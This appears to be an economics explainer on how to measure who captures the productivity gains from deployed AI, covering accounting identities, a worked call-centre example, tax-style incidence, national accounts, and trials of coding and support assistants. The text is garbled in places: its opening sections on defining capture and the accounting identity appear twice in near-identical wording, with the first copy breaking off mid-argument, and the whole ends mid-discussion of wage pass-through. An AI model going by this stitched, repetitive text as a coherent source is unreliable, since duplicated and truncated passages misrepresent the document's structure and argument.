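# Measuring who captures the productivity gains from deployed AI systems

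## What it means to capture a productivity gain

A productivity gain from artificial intelligence (AI) is the extra output people produce with the same effort, or the resources they save in producing the same output, valued in money and net of the real cost of running the AI. A group captures the part of that gain it ends up with after wages, prices and fees have adjusted. The size of a gain and its capture need separate measurement, because a large gain is compatible with almost any split. For example, a trial in which support agents handle 15 percent more calls with an AI assistant shows the size of a gain, but not whether the agents' pay, the employer's profit or the customers' bills will change. Forecasts that AI will concentrate economic and political power depend on how the gain is split.

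Four groups can capture part of a productivity gain from AI. Workers receive their part as higher pay or more free time. Consumers receive theirs as lower prices, better products or free services. Deploying firms, the businesses that use AI in their own production, receive profit. AI suppliers receive fees. Suppliers include AI developers, which train models and sell access to them, and compute owners, which make, own or rent out the hardware that AI runs on. Developers pay part of their fee income to compute owners. One person can belong to several groups. For example, a nurse with a pension earns a wage, buys things and may own a small stake in a chip maker.

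*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that the division of productivity gains depends on whether AI complements or replaces people in particular tasks, who owns the system and the data that improve it, how hard firms compete for customers, and how much bargaining power workers have. Controlled experiments show substantial gains on single tasks, but the paper cautions that these results are not evidence that workers will receive the surplus.

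### The accounting identity

Every dollar a firm takes in goes out again under some heading, if profit counts as a heading:

revenue = wages + payments for capital + payments for AI + profit

Payments for capital cover buildings, equipment and interest; a fuller version would add electricity, materials and other purchases. Profit is whatever remains, so the equation holds by construction. If AI cuts the hours a firm needs to serve the same customers, the wage bill falls and something else must change for the equation to balance. The remaining staff may earn more per hour, the firm may cut its prices and take in less revenue, the AI supplier may collect a fee, or profit may rise. A landlord might also manage to charge more. An estimate of who captures the saving has therefore left someone out if the shares add up to less than the whole, or counted someone twice if they add up to more.

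In the early 1970s, French economists turned this identity into a measuring method called surplus accounting. IÉSEG's *Who profits from productivity gains*, an interview with two of the business school's researchers, traces the method to CERC, a research centre on incomes and costs, and to state companies such as the railway SNCF. *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries* (Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah, 2014) splits every change in revenue or cost into a quantity part and a price part. The quantity parts add up to the productivity surplus, which is output growth less input growth at given prices. The price parts are what each party gained, such as lower prices for customers or higher pay per worker for employees. Since payments use up all revenue in both years, the surplus must equal the sum of the price parts.

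Applied to 63 US industries from 1987 to 2011, the method attributed 51 percent of the accumulated surplus to employees, 38 percent to profits, and 11.5 percent to suppliers of materials and services. Customers lost on balance because the relative prices of final goods rose. I would not rely heavily on the profit figure.

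## What it means to capture a productivity gain

An artificial intelligence (AI) system creates a productivity gain when it lets people produce more with the same effort, or the same amount with less. The gain is the money value of the extra output or saved resources, minus the real cost of running the AI. A group captures the part of the gain that it ends up with after wages, prices and fees have adjusted. The size of a gain and its split need to be measured separately. For example, a trial in which support agents handle 15 percent more calls with an AI assistant measures the size of a gain, but not whether the agents' pay, the employer's profit or the customers' bills will change. Forecasts that AI will concentrate economic and political power depend on who captures the gains, because a large gain can be split in almost any way.

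Four groups can capture part of a productivity gain. Workers receive higher pay or more free time. Consumers receive lower prices, better products or free services. Deploying firms, the businesses that use AI in their own production, receive profit. AI suppliers receive fees. These suppliers include AI developers, which train models and sell access to them, and compute owners, which make, own or rent out the hardware that AI runs on. Developers pay part of their fee income to compute owners. One person can belong to several groups. For example, a nurse earns a wage, buys goods and may own a small share of a chip maker through a pension.

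According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), how productivity gains are split depends on whether AI complements or replaces people in particular tasks, who owns the system and the data that improve it, how hard firms compete for customers, and how much bargaining power workers have. Controlled experiments show substantial gains on single tasks, but the paper warns that these gains are not evidence that workers will receive the surplus.

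### The accounting identity

Every dollar a firm takes in goes out again under some heading, if profit counts as a heading:

revenue = wages + payments for capital + payments for AI + profit

Payments for capital cover buildings, equipment and interest; a fuller version would add electricity, materials and other purchases. Profit is whatever remains, so the equation always balances. If AI cuts the hours a firm needs to serve the same customers, the wage bill falls and something else in the equation must change. The remaining staff may earn more per hour, the firm may cut its prices and take in less revenue, the AI supplier may collect a fee, or profit may rise. A landlord might also manage to charge more. If the shares in an estimate of capture don't add up to the whole saving, the estimate has missed someone or counted someone twice.

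French economists turned this identity into a measuring method, surplus accounting, in the early 1970s. *Who profits from productivity gains*, an interview with two researchers at the French business school IÉSEG, traces the method to CERC, a research centre on incomes and costs, and to state companies such as the railway SNCF. *Generation and Distribution of Total Factor Productivity Gains in US Industries* (Boussemart, Leleu and Mensah, 2014) splits every change in revenue or cost into a quantity part and a price part. The quantity parts add up to the productivity surplus, which is output growth less input growth at given prices. The price parts are what each party gained. For example, customers gain from a cheaper product and employees gain from higher pay per worker. Since payments use up all revenue in both years, the surplus must equal the sum of the price parts.

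One study of 63 US industries from 1987 to 2011 found that employees received 51 percent of the accumulated surplus, profits 38 percent, and suppliers of materials and services 11.5 percent. Customers lost on balance because the relative prices of final goods rose. The profit figure may overstate capture, because the method holds the volume of profit constant and so counts profit that merely keeps pace with a growing economy. Top earners took most of the employees' share. Individual industries can differ greatly from the average. In car making, IÉSEG reports, 94 percent went to customers and 4 percent to employees.

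### A call-centre example

A hypothetical call centre handles 1 million contacts a year at $5 each. Of its $5 million in revenue, $4 million goes to payroll and $1 million covers capital and profit. An AI assistant raises the number of contacts handled per working hour by 15 percent. Volume stays at 1 million, so the firm needs about 87 percent of the hours (1/1.15) and saves $0.52 million in wages. It pays $0.2 million a year for the AI. Running the AI uses $0.1 million of real resources, such as electricity, engineers' time and wear on the chips. The remaining staff get a 1 percent raise, which costs the firm $0.035 million, and the firm cuts its price by 2 cents per contact, which costs it $0.02 million.

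| $ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| Wages | 4.00 | 3.51 |
| Payment for AI | 0 | 0.20 |
| Capital and profit | 1.00 | 1.27 |

The productivity gain is the wage saving less the real resource cost, or $0.42 million. The firm keeps $0.267 million of it, about 63 percent. AI suppliers get their fee less the resource cost, which is 24 percent of the gain. Workers get 8 percent and consumers 5 percent.

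The call centre's own books would give a different answer because they omit the supplier's $0.1 million margin, which appears only in the supplier's accounts. After the $0.2 million fee, the call centre has $0.32 million to divide among itself, its staff and its customers. An analyst with data from the call centre alone would put the call centre's share at 83 percent and miss the supplier's.

Even the full split leaves things out, most seriously the people who lost their jobs. The workers' 8 percent covers only those who stayed. Suppose the displaced workers find new jobs at 10 percent less pay. Together they lose $0.052 million a year, which is more than their former colleagues gained, so workers as a group end up worse off. If the lower pay reflects lower output in the new jobs, the total gain also shrinks to about $0.37 million. A period of unemployment would increase the workers' loss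 and reduce the total gain further.

The identity also leaves out changes in quality, whether for better or worse. If callers get better answers and value the improvement at 5 cents a contact, they gain an uncounted $0.05 million, two and a half times what the price cut gave them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives more accurate search, better diagnostics and improved teaching tools as examples of improvements whose value to users may exceed anything that conventional measures record.

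Rivals can buy the same AI. If they undercut the call centre until its extra profit is gone, the price falls to about $4.71 and the customers' share of the gain rises from 5 percent to 68 percent, with no change in the technology.

### Incidence

That jump is a matter of incidence, meaning who gains or pays once prices have adjusted. The concept comes from the study of taxes. US law splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but *Tax Incidence* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) reports the standard view among economists that employees bear all of it. An AI cost saving works like a tax in reverse. The deploying firm receives it first and may then pass it forward to customers through lower prices or backward to workers through higher pay. Pass-through is the fraction the firm passes on.

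For a competitive market, Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, give the pass-through of a cost change into prices as

ρ = 1 / (1 + εD/εS)

where εD is the elasticity of demand (the percentage change in purchases for a 1 percent change in price) and εS the same for supply. With εD at 0.5 and εS at 2, ρ is 0.8, and customers get 80 cents of each dollar saved. If firms can expand at constant cost, supply is extremely elastic and customers get practically everything.

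The call-centre example holds volume fixed, so it omits a gain that arises under monopoly. When a monopolist's costs fall slightly, its profit rises by the full saving, and customers gain a further fraction ρ of the saving through lower prices. The total gain exceeds the saving because the lower price brings back some of the sales lost to the monopolist's high price. At a ρ of 0.5, each dollar saved produces $1.50 in gains, a dollar for the firm and 50 cents for its customers. In the call centre, cost per contact fell by about 29 cents after the fee and the raise, and the price fell by 2 cents. This 7 percent pass-through suggests weak competition, or that rivals have not had time to react.

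The gains and losses from AI also reach people who have no dealings with the adopting firm. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers, needs others to build it, and makes a third group, such as nurses, more productive. The wages of replaceable workers fall with the price of AI even as total output rises. The wages of AI's builders grow faster than output, and nurses' wages grow at the same rate as output. The fall in replaceable workers' wages follows from the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for them in producing final goods, which is stronger than most current evidence supports for most jobs. But if their wages do fall this way, replaceable workers whose employers never bought AI also lose, and a comparison of adopting and non-adopting firms will miss that loss.

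### Rent, ordinary returns and time

Part of what each group receives is an ordinary return, and the rest is rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use. In the example, the $0.1 million resource cost includes an ordinary return on the chips, and the supplier's other $0.1 million is rent. The 10 percent that displaced workers lost was also rent if their old employer had been paying them that much more than anyone else would.

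How much counts as rent depends on the time horizon. A developer spends heavily on training a model before the first sale. Once the model exists, the developer would rather sell access at any price above running cost than not sell it, so in the short run everything above running cost is rent. Over several years, the developer must recover its training costs or it will not train a successor, so part of the $0.1 million is an ordinary return. Part of the call centre's profit can also be an ordinary return if the firm spent heavily on installing the system.

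Boussemart and colleagues found that pay in an industry was almost unrelated to that industry's productivity growth, and that industries with fast productivity growth mainly benefited their customers and owners. One possible explanation is that employers compete for workers across industries, so in the long run a call-centre worker's pay depends on what other employers offer. A study of AI's first year in one company and a study of a decade can therefore reach different conclusions about workers and both be correct.

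*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) distinguishes two ways that suppliers collect rents: a usage fee, which raises the customer firm's cost per unit of output, and a fixed access fee, which discourages new firms from entering the market. In its model, a cap on one fee shifts the rent to the other, so an estimate that uses only the listed price per unit of usage may miss much of the rent. High fees also reduce the productivity gain by slowing adoption. That is one reason *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) concludes that an AI firm that cared about public welfare as well as profit should price closer to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request.

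### Where the fee goes in the national accounts

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines value added as gross output (for most industries, sales) minus intermediate inputs, the goods and services used up in production. Value added also equals the sum of employee compensation, taxes on production less subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which includes profit and income from capital. The value added of all industries sums to gross domestic product (GDP).

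An AI subscription is an intermediate input, like electricity. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. The company's value added is $75. The other $25 is the AI provider's value added, of which $20 goes to the provider's staff and $5 is surplus. The value of any time the tool saved should show up in the software company's surplus, but the paper notes that it can't be identified separately there.

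The call centre's value added also falls, from $5 million to $4.78 million, although it answers as many calls as before. Customers receive $0.02 million of the difference, and the $0.2 million fee goes to the AI developer and whoever sells the developer computing power. Adding up those companies' value added counts the fee only once, whereas adding up their revenues would count it several times. If the supplier is foreign, the fee is no longer part of the country's value added. Athey and Scott Morton show that a country importing AI from a supplier with market power can end up poorer overall, with lower wages for displaced workers and few of the savings kept in the country.

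The form of the contract also affects measured value added. If the call centre had paid a developer to build it a custom AI application, the accountants would have recorded the payment as an investment and not deducted it from value added. Two firms with much the same technology can therefore report different figures. The OECD notes that there is still no standardized definition of AI investment as an asset category.

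### The dual, and what income leaves out

For a whole economy the identity gives a second way to measure productivity. Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, start from the equality between the value of output and the value of inputs and work out how both sides grow. Growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, equals the growth of output quantities less the growth of input quantities. It also equals the growth of input prices less the growth of output prices. Economists call the price version the dual. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, derives it from output = capital income + wages, with everything in real terms:

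productivity growth = (capital's share × growth in the return per unit of capital) + (labor's share × growth in the real wage)

Real payments per hour of work and per machine can both keep rising only if the same inputs produce more output. Suppose AI raises productivity by 1 percent, labor receives 60 percent of income, and capital receives the rest. If the return on capital does not change, real wages rise by 1.7 percent. If wages do not change, the return on capital rises by 2.5 percent. If AI is raising measured productivity, someone's real income per hour or per machine must be growing.

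Barro's derivation doesn't assume competition, so the two calculations must agree whenever the data are consistent. For Singapore, estimates from quantities put productivity growth near zero, while the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh got 2.2 percent a year from wages and returns on capital. Barro traces the gap to conflicting figures for capital. The dual is therefore a useful check on the data, but it detects rent poorly because, with only two kinds of input, a monopolist's profit is counted in the return on capital.

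All of this counts income, which can differ from welfare, or how well off people are. Jorgenson and Griliches confine their accounts to market transactions, which excludes free chatbots and any free time that workers gain. Fullerton and Metcalf measure the burden of a tax by the lump sum a person would give up to avoid it. The same idea applies to benefits, but it requires knowing people's preferences, which company books don't record.

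Basu, Pascali and colleagues prove in *Productivity, Welfare, and Reallocation* that current and expected future productivity growth summarizes the change in welfare of a representative consumer who takes prices as given. But this one consumer represents a call centre's owners, workers and customers alike, so in the model it makes no difference which of them captures the gain.

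## Measuring the size of the gain with deployment experiments

An analyst has to estimate a productivity gain before estimating who captured it. The best evidence comes from deployment experiments, in which a firm or research team gives an AI tool to some people, withholds it from others and compares the results. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from differences in what the experimenters randomize, what they measure and whom they compare.

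### The unit, the outcome and the comparison group

Experimenters can randomize tasks, workers, teams, workplaces or whole markets. If they randomize tasks, each person may use AI on some tasks but not others, chosen at random. Differences in skill between people then cancel out, so a small sample can be enough. If they randomize workers, each person keeps one way of working for months, so the result includes learning and habit. Randomizing larger units captures more of the changes AI causes around the worker, such as in reviewing, staffing, pay and prices, but there are fewer units to compare. A company with 5,000 programmers may have only ten offices, and chance differences between ten offices can hide a real effect.

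Trials that assign AI to small units are also vulnerable to spillovers, the effects of one person's AI use on a colleague's work. Suppose a lottery gives an AI tool to half the programmers on a team. The tool raises its users' output by 30 percent, but everyone on the team has to review the extra code, which reduces each person's output by 5 percent. The treated programmers still produce 30 percent more than the untreated ones, so the trial's estimate of the gain is 30 percent, but the team as a whole produces only 9 percent more than it would without the tool. If everyone had the tool and reviewing reduced each person's output by 10 percent, the team would produce 17 percent more.

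*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview study of software engineering, describes the risk that individuals look faster while creating review and maintenance work for others. Spillovers can also hide a gain, for example when support agents without the assistant copy good answers from colleagues who have it. Randomizing whole teams keeps most of these effects within a single experimental group.

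Time per task is the easiest outcome to record, followed by output per hour or week. Neither measures quality, so careful trials add error rates, blind grading or customer ratings. Revenue is already in money, but it can overstate the gain to the economy. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research, reports that customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent in online retail experiments. If some of those sales came from rival shops, they were a gain to the retailer but not to the economy. Percentage gains in speed or output leave out the real cost of running the AI.

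The comparison group can be people without the tool, people who will get it later, or people with an older one. Since many people never use a tool they have access to, researchers often report the effect of use as well as the effect of access:

effect of use = difference in average output / difference in the share of people using the tool

If 45 percent of the treated group and 5 percent of the control group use the tool, and the treated group produces 10 percent more, then use raises output by 25 percent, assuming that access affects output only through use. The 10 percent figure is often better for studying capture, because a firm that buys a licence for every employee gets 10 percent more output for its money.

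### Support agents and programmers

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced a chat assistant in stages. Access to the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a think-tank review, Fruits and Stout (2026) put the gain for the least skilled fifth at 36 percent and add that fewer new agents quit. Lower turnover cuts the firm's recruiting and training costs, a saving that issues per hour does not measure.

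The order of the rollout was not random, so the estimate relies on difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that has the tool with the change in a similar group that does not have it yet. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

Lotteries avoid that assumption. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed three company trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. The study counted pull requests, which are batches of finished code that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. The table gives the estimated effect of using the tool.

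| Company | Programmers | Unit of randomization | Increase in weekly pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from September 2022 | 1,746 | Individuals and teams | 27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture, from July 2023 | 320 | Individuals | 17.9% (18.7) |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer, autumn 2023 | 3,054 | Teams, by date of access | 54.0% (42.6) |
| Pooled | 4,867 | | 26.1% (10.3) |

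The standard error measures noise, and the range within two standard errors of the pooled figure is about 5 to 47 percent. Only the Microsoft estimate is clearly different from zero. Pooling gives more weight to more precise estimates, so the Microsoft estimate gets about 64 percent of the total weight.

Low uptake caused much of the noise in the estimates. Only 8.5 percent of Microsoft's treated group signed up in the first two weeks, and the company opened the tool to the control group soon after reminder emails had raised that share. In all three companies, 30 to 40 percent of programmers never tried Copilot. Another Accenture trial failed when a layoff affected 42 percent of its participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the pooled gain to 21 percent.

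Cui and colleagues also estimated the effects by difference-in-differences on the same data, ignoring the lotteries. The estimated pooled gain fell from 26 percent to 6 percent, while Accenture's rose from 18 percent to 53 percent. Studies of rollouts without a lottery can therefore overstate or understate the gain when they compare adopters with non-adopters.

Earlier experiments used short tasks outside ordinary work and found larger effects. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers built a small web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8 percent faster. According to Fruits and Stout, Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment gave ChatGPT to some of 453 professionals, which cut their time by about 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, according to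 Imas, GPT-4 sped up suitable tasks by 25 percent, but its users did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond its abilities.

The writing and consulting results are now out of date, because AI developers have replaced those models several times and current agents carry out whole tasks that the older chatbots could only help with. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gives more current evidence on the same question. It gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4.1. According to Imas, the assistant closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. Most of the gap came back when participants worked without it. Trials at work have superseded all of these experiments as evidence about jobs.

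### METR's trials and the missing control group

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial to find a loss, run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent. Studies that rely on workers' own reports of saved time could contain errors that large.

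The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools. METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

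METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which were likely the ones where AI helped most. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to count the hours spent on any one task. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the selection bias worse.

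*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that didn't require anyone to give up AI. All participants spent eight hours speeding up the same piece of software, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain from a better model, and the gain over having no AI could be much larger. The gain from a better model is useful for studying capture because an AI developer's advantage over the next-best model limits how much extra it can charge.

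AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One reason is that people use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with a coding agent. The savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across seven people, and METR's researcher treats them as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain.

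AI developers are heavy users of AI. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day implies that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some colleagues disagree. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). When a developer uses its own AI to build better models, the gain may appear as a stronger product long before it reaches revenue.

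### Workplace trials of 2026

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. AI assistance made service faster, raised customers' ratings, and narrowed the ratings gap between stronger and weaker agents, but it did not reduce the number of customers who came back with the same problem. The faster service saved agents' time, but the repeat contacts do not confirm the improvement in problem-solving that the ratings alone would have suggested. Some top performers did worse with the assistant, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

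The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, measured both labor and quality. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard practice, in which two specialists read each scan. According to Imas, the AI-supported group required 44 percent fewer readings than the standard group (61,248 versus 109,692), and screening detected more cancers in it (338 versus 262). The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 percent in both groups. AI replaced part of the checking, and the trial followed patients for long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

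The trial shows that patients in the AI group captured part of the gain as better detection, but it does not show who captured the saved reading time. A clinic could have used that time to shorten waiting lists, lighten radiologists' workloads or employ fewer radiologists.

### Why the gain shrinks on the way to firm output

Researchers mostly run trials in occupations where AI already works well and output is easy to count, so a 15 percent gain among support agents is weak evidence about gains for nurses or electricians. Even in these occupations, the tool usually helps with only part of the job. A programmer who spends 30 percent of the week writing code and halves that time saves 15 percent of the week.

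In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain through the stages of software production for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similar programmer from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the same date were probably using AI privately. Together, autocomplete and two generations of agents raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and software releases by 30 percent. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

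The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is a human bottleneck. Someone still has to review the code, decide what to release and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, meaning that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, the relation looks like this:

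output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it, both equal to 1 at the start. With H unchanged, output rises by 21 percent if AI doubles A, and by only 26 percent if AI supplies unlimited code. Further gains have to come from more human effort or from AI taking over the later stages, as it did in Sweden, where it replaced one of the two readers for many scans.

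Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck inside companies. They compared 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Agents raised the three measures of code output by 20 to 30 percent. Completed issues and projects rose slightly, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more code back for changes. Total employment did not change measurably either, so these firms were not, on average, using the extra code to cut staff.

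These coding gains are far below the 180 percent gain on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone in a firm that adopted the tools, including people who never used them. Neither study assigned the tools by lottery, but Chen and Stratton's is closer to what an owner or an economist needs because it measures finished work across the whole firm.

Firms may also lack the investments that make AI useful. Imas cites a study of more than 12,000 European firms by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026). They estimate that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent on average, and that each extra percentage point of spending on training added 5.9 points to the gain. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that rigid targets and poor incentives can cancel the gain, though they offer a model and no new data. A new tool can also lower measured productivity at first,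 while staff spend time on training and reorganization that the accounts do not count as output. That would help explain why more than 80 percent of the firms in one large executive survey reported no effect on employment or productivity so far.

Finally, people spend some of the saved time on other things. Fruits and Stout describe accountants who moved about 9 percent of their hours from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients. That work may be worth more than the data entry, but a count of ledgers would not include it. Other people take the time as leisure. One interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* proposed a "swimming-pool metric", meaning whether staff had more time to enjoy life outside work. If a worker does the same job in less time and goes home early, a trial that measures only output will show no gain, even though there was one and the worker captured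 all of it. Surveys of time savings in Denmark and time use in Korea therefore help to measure the workers' share.

### Why most trials cannot reveal capture

A lottery between colleagues can show what AI does to their output. It can't show what AI does to anything the colleagues share. Suppose an employee's pay is

pay = s + b × output

where s is the company's pay scale for the job and b is a bonus rate. If AI raises the treated group's output by 15 percent, the trial can detect the extra bonus. If there is no bonus, the treated and untreated groups earn the same, and a careless reader might conclude that workers capture nothing. But suppose the company, having seen the results, raises s for everyone, or holds it down because the assistant has made novices easier to hire. Both groups' pay moves together, so the trial shows no effect.

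A trial among agents also contains no price comparison, because customers pay the same for support whichever agent answers. Companies negotiate the AI fee for the whole organisation, and pilot users may pay a discounted rate or nothing. In Microsoft's Copilot trial, the supplier was a Microsoft subsidiary, so any fee was a transfer within one group.

Most trials are also too short to show changes in pay. The three that Cui and colleagues analyzed lasted two to eight months before everyone had access, and many companies review pay only once a year. Staffing changes can also end a trial early, as the Accenture layoff did. The paper doesn't link that layoff to AI, but layoffs caused by AI would disrupt a trial in the same way, just when the effect on workers appeared.

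A few trials come closer. In Merali's 2024 experiment with 300 professional translators, which Fruits and Stout summarize, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the AI model cut translation time by 12.3 percent and raised translators' earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. With a fixed payment per job, the time saving alone would raise earnings per minute by 14 percent, most of the increase. Whether translators keep the extra earnings outside the experiment depends on whether clients cut the payment per job once they know the work takes less time.

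Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 assistant for five months and recorded their businesses' revenue and profit. According to Imas, the assistant had no significant average effect, but businesses that had been doing well improved by roughly 15 percent and weak ones did about 8 to 10 percent worse. The owner of a very small business is often also its main worker, so even a clear rise in profit would not show how a larger firm would divide the gain between owners and staff.

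Randomizing firms also misestimates the effect on prices if the whole industry is going to adopt AI. In the call-centre example, customers received 5 percent of the gain when only one firm had the AI and 68 percent once its rivals had it too. A trial that gives AI to a few scattered firms measures something close to the 5 percent.

### A trial that could measure capture

A trial that measures who captures the gains has to randomize at the level where pay and prices are set. It needs an industry that hires and sells locally, such as bookkeeping or dentistry, and towns far enough apart that staff and customers rarely move between them. A lottery would decide whether none, half or all of the participating firms in each town receive AI. In towns where half receive it, a second lottery would pick the firms.

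Comparing fully treated towns with untreated ones gives the effect of industry-wide adoption. In the half-treated towns, the difference between firms with and without AI shows how much a firm gains by having it before its rivals do. Comparing the firms without AI in those towns with firms in untreated towns shows how rivals' AI affects a firm that has none. If the firms without AI have to cut prices, or raise pay to keep staff, a trial that randomized only firms would have counted that spillover as part of the gain.

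The number of towns depends on how noisy pay is. A standard rule for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect is

towns per group = 2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of pay growth across towns and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. With a spread of 2 percentage points and an effect of 1 point, the size of the raise in the call-centre example, the trial needs about 63 towns per group and 190 in all. Profit margins vary more than pay, so measuring the firms' share precisely would take more.

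Few control groups will now agree to work without AI, so firms in the control towns should keep whatever AI they buy themselves. Treated firms would receive a much stronger package, with agents for the whole office, training and help reorganizing the work. The trial then measures how much more firms gain from deep adoption than from ordinary adoption, and it fails if the control firms catch up. Every firm should pay the normal AI fee and receive the same lump sum for taking part. Subsidizing AI use instead would make running costs artificially low, which would distort both the firms' prices and the suppliers' share of the gain.

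| What to record | Where to find it | Whose share it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and hours, including those of people who leave | Payroll, then tax records | Workers |
| Free time during and after work | Time diaries | Workers |
| Hires, departures and use of contractors | Payroll and invoices | Workers, and the size of the gain |
| Prices for a fixed list of services, with their quality | Invoices, repeat visits, blind grading | Consumers |
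| Revenue, other costs and margins | Company accounts | Deploying firms |
| AI bill, split into usage fees and fixed fees | Supplier invoices | AI suppliers |

Workers who leave matter because dismissing the lowest-paid staff can raise a firm's average pay even if no one gets a raise. The supplier's invoices show only the fee, so the researchers would also need to estimate the real cost of running the AI. They could then check whether the four groups' shares add up to the whole gain.

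The trial should collect records for a year before the lottery and at least two years after it. A firm that adopts AI in March may not revise its pay scale until January, and its managers may not know by then how much they are saving, so the pay round after that better shows how much of the gain reaches workers. Two years would also reveal slower effects on skill. Shen and Tamkin, whose work Imas summarizes, had 52 software engineers learn a new programming library. Those with AI scored 50 percent on a test afterwards, against 67 percent for those without. If that loss persists at work, it could shrink the early gain or weaken workers' bargaining power.

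Even a trial on this scale would miss some effects of national adoption. If bookkeepers lose work across the whole country, they may compete for other jobs and lower the pay in those jobs, while most of those who lose work in a treated town could find work nearby. AI suppliers have little reason to change their prices because of a trial in a few dozen towns, but they might raise them once a whole industry depends on their models.

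## Measuring what workers receive

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence on the workers' share comes from linking people's AI use to their payroll records. Economists summarize this evidence with wage pass-through, the percentage rise in pay divided by the percentage rise in productivity.

### Pass-through and the older estimates

Suppose an office worker saves 3 percent of her working time with a chatbot, and her pay rises by 0.15 percent as a result. Her pass-through is 0.15/3, or 5 percent. At 100 percent, her pay would rise by the same percentage as her productivity.

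A worker's share of each extra dollar equals pass-through multiplied by labor's share of the firm's value added. If pay makes up 60 percent of value added, 3 percent more output from this worker is worth $2,500, and her $75 raise is 3 cents of each extra dollar. Kline and co-authors estimated from US patents that workers receive 29 cents of each extra dollar, which would correspond to a pass-through of about 48 percent if pay were 60 percent of value added.

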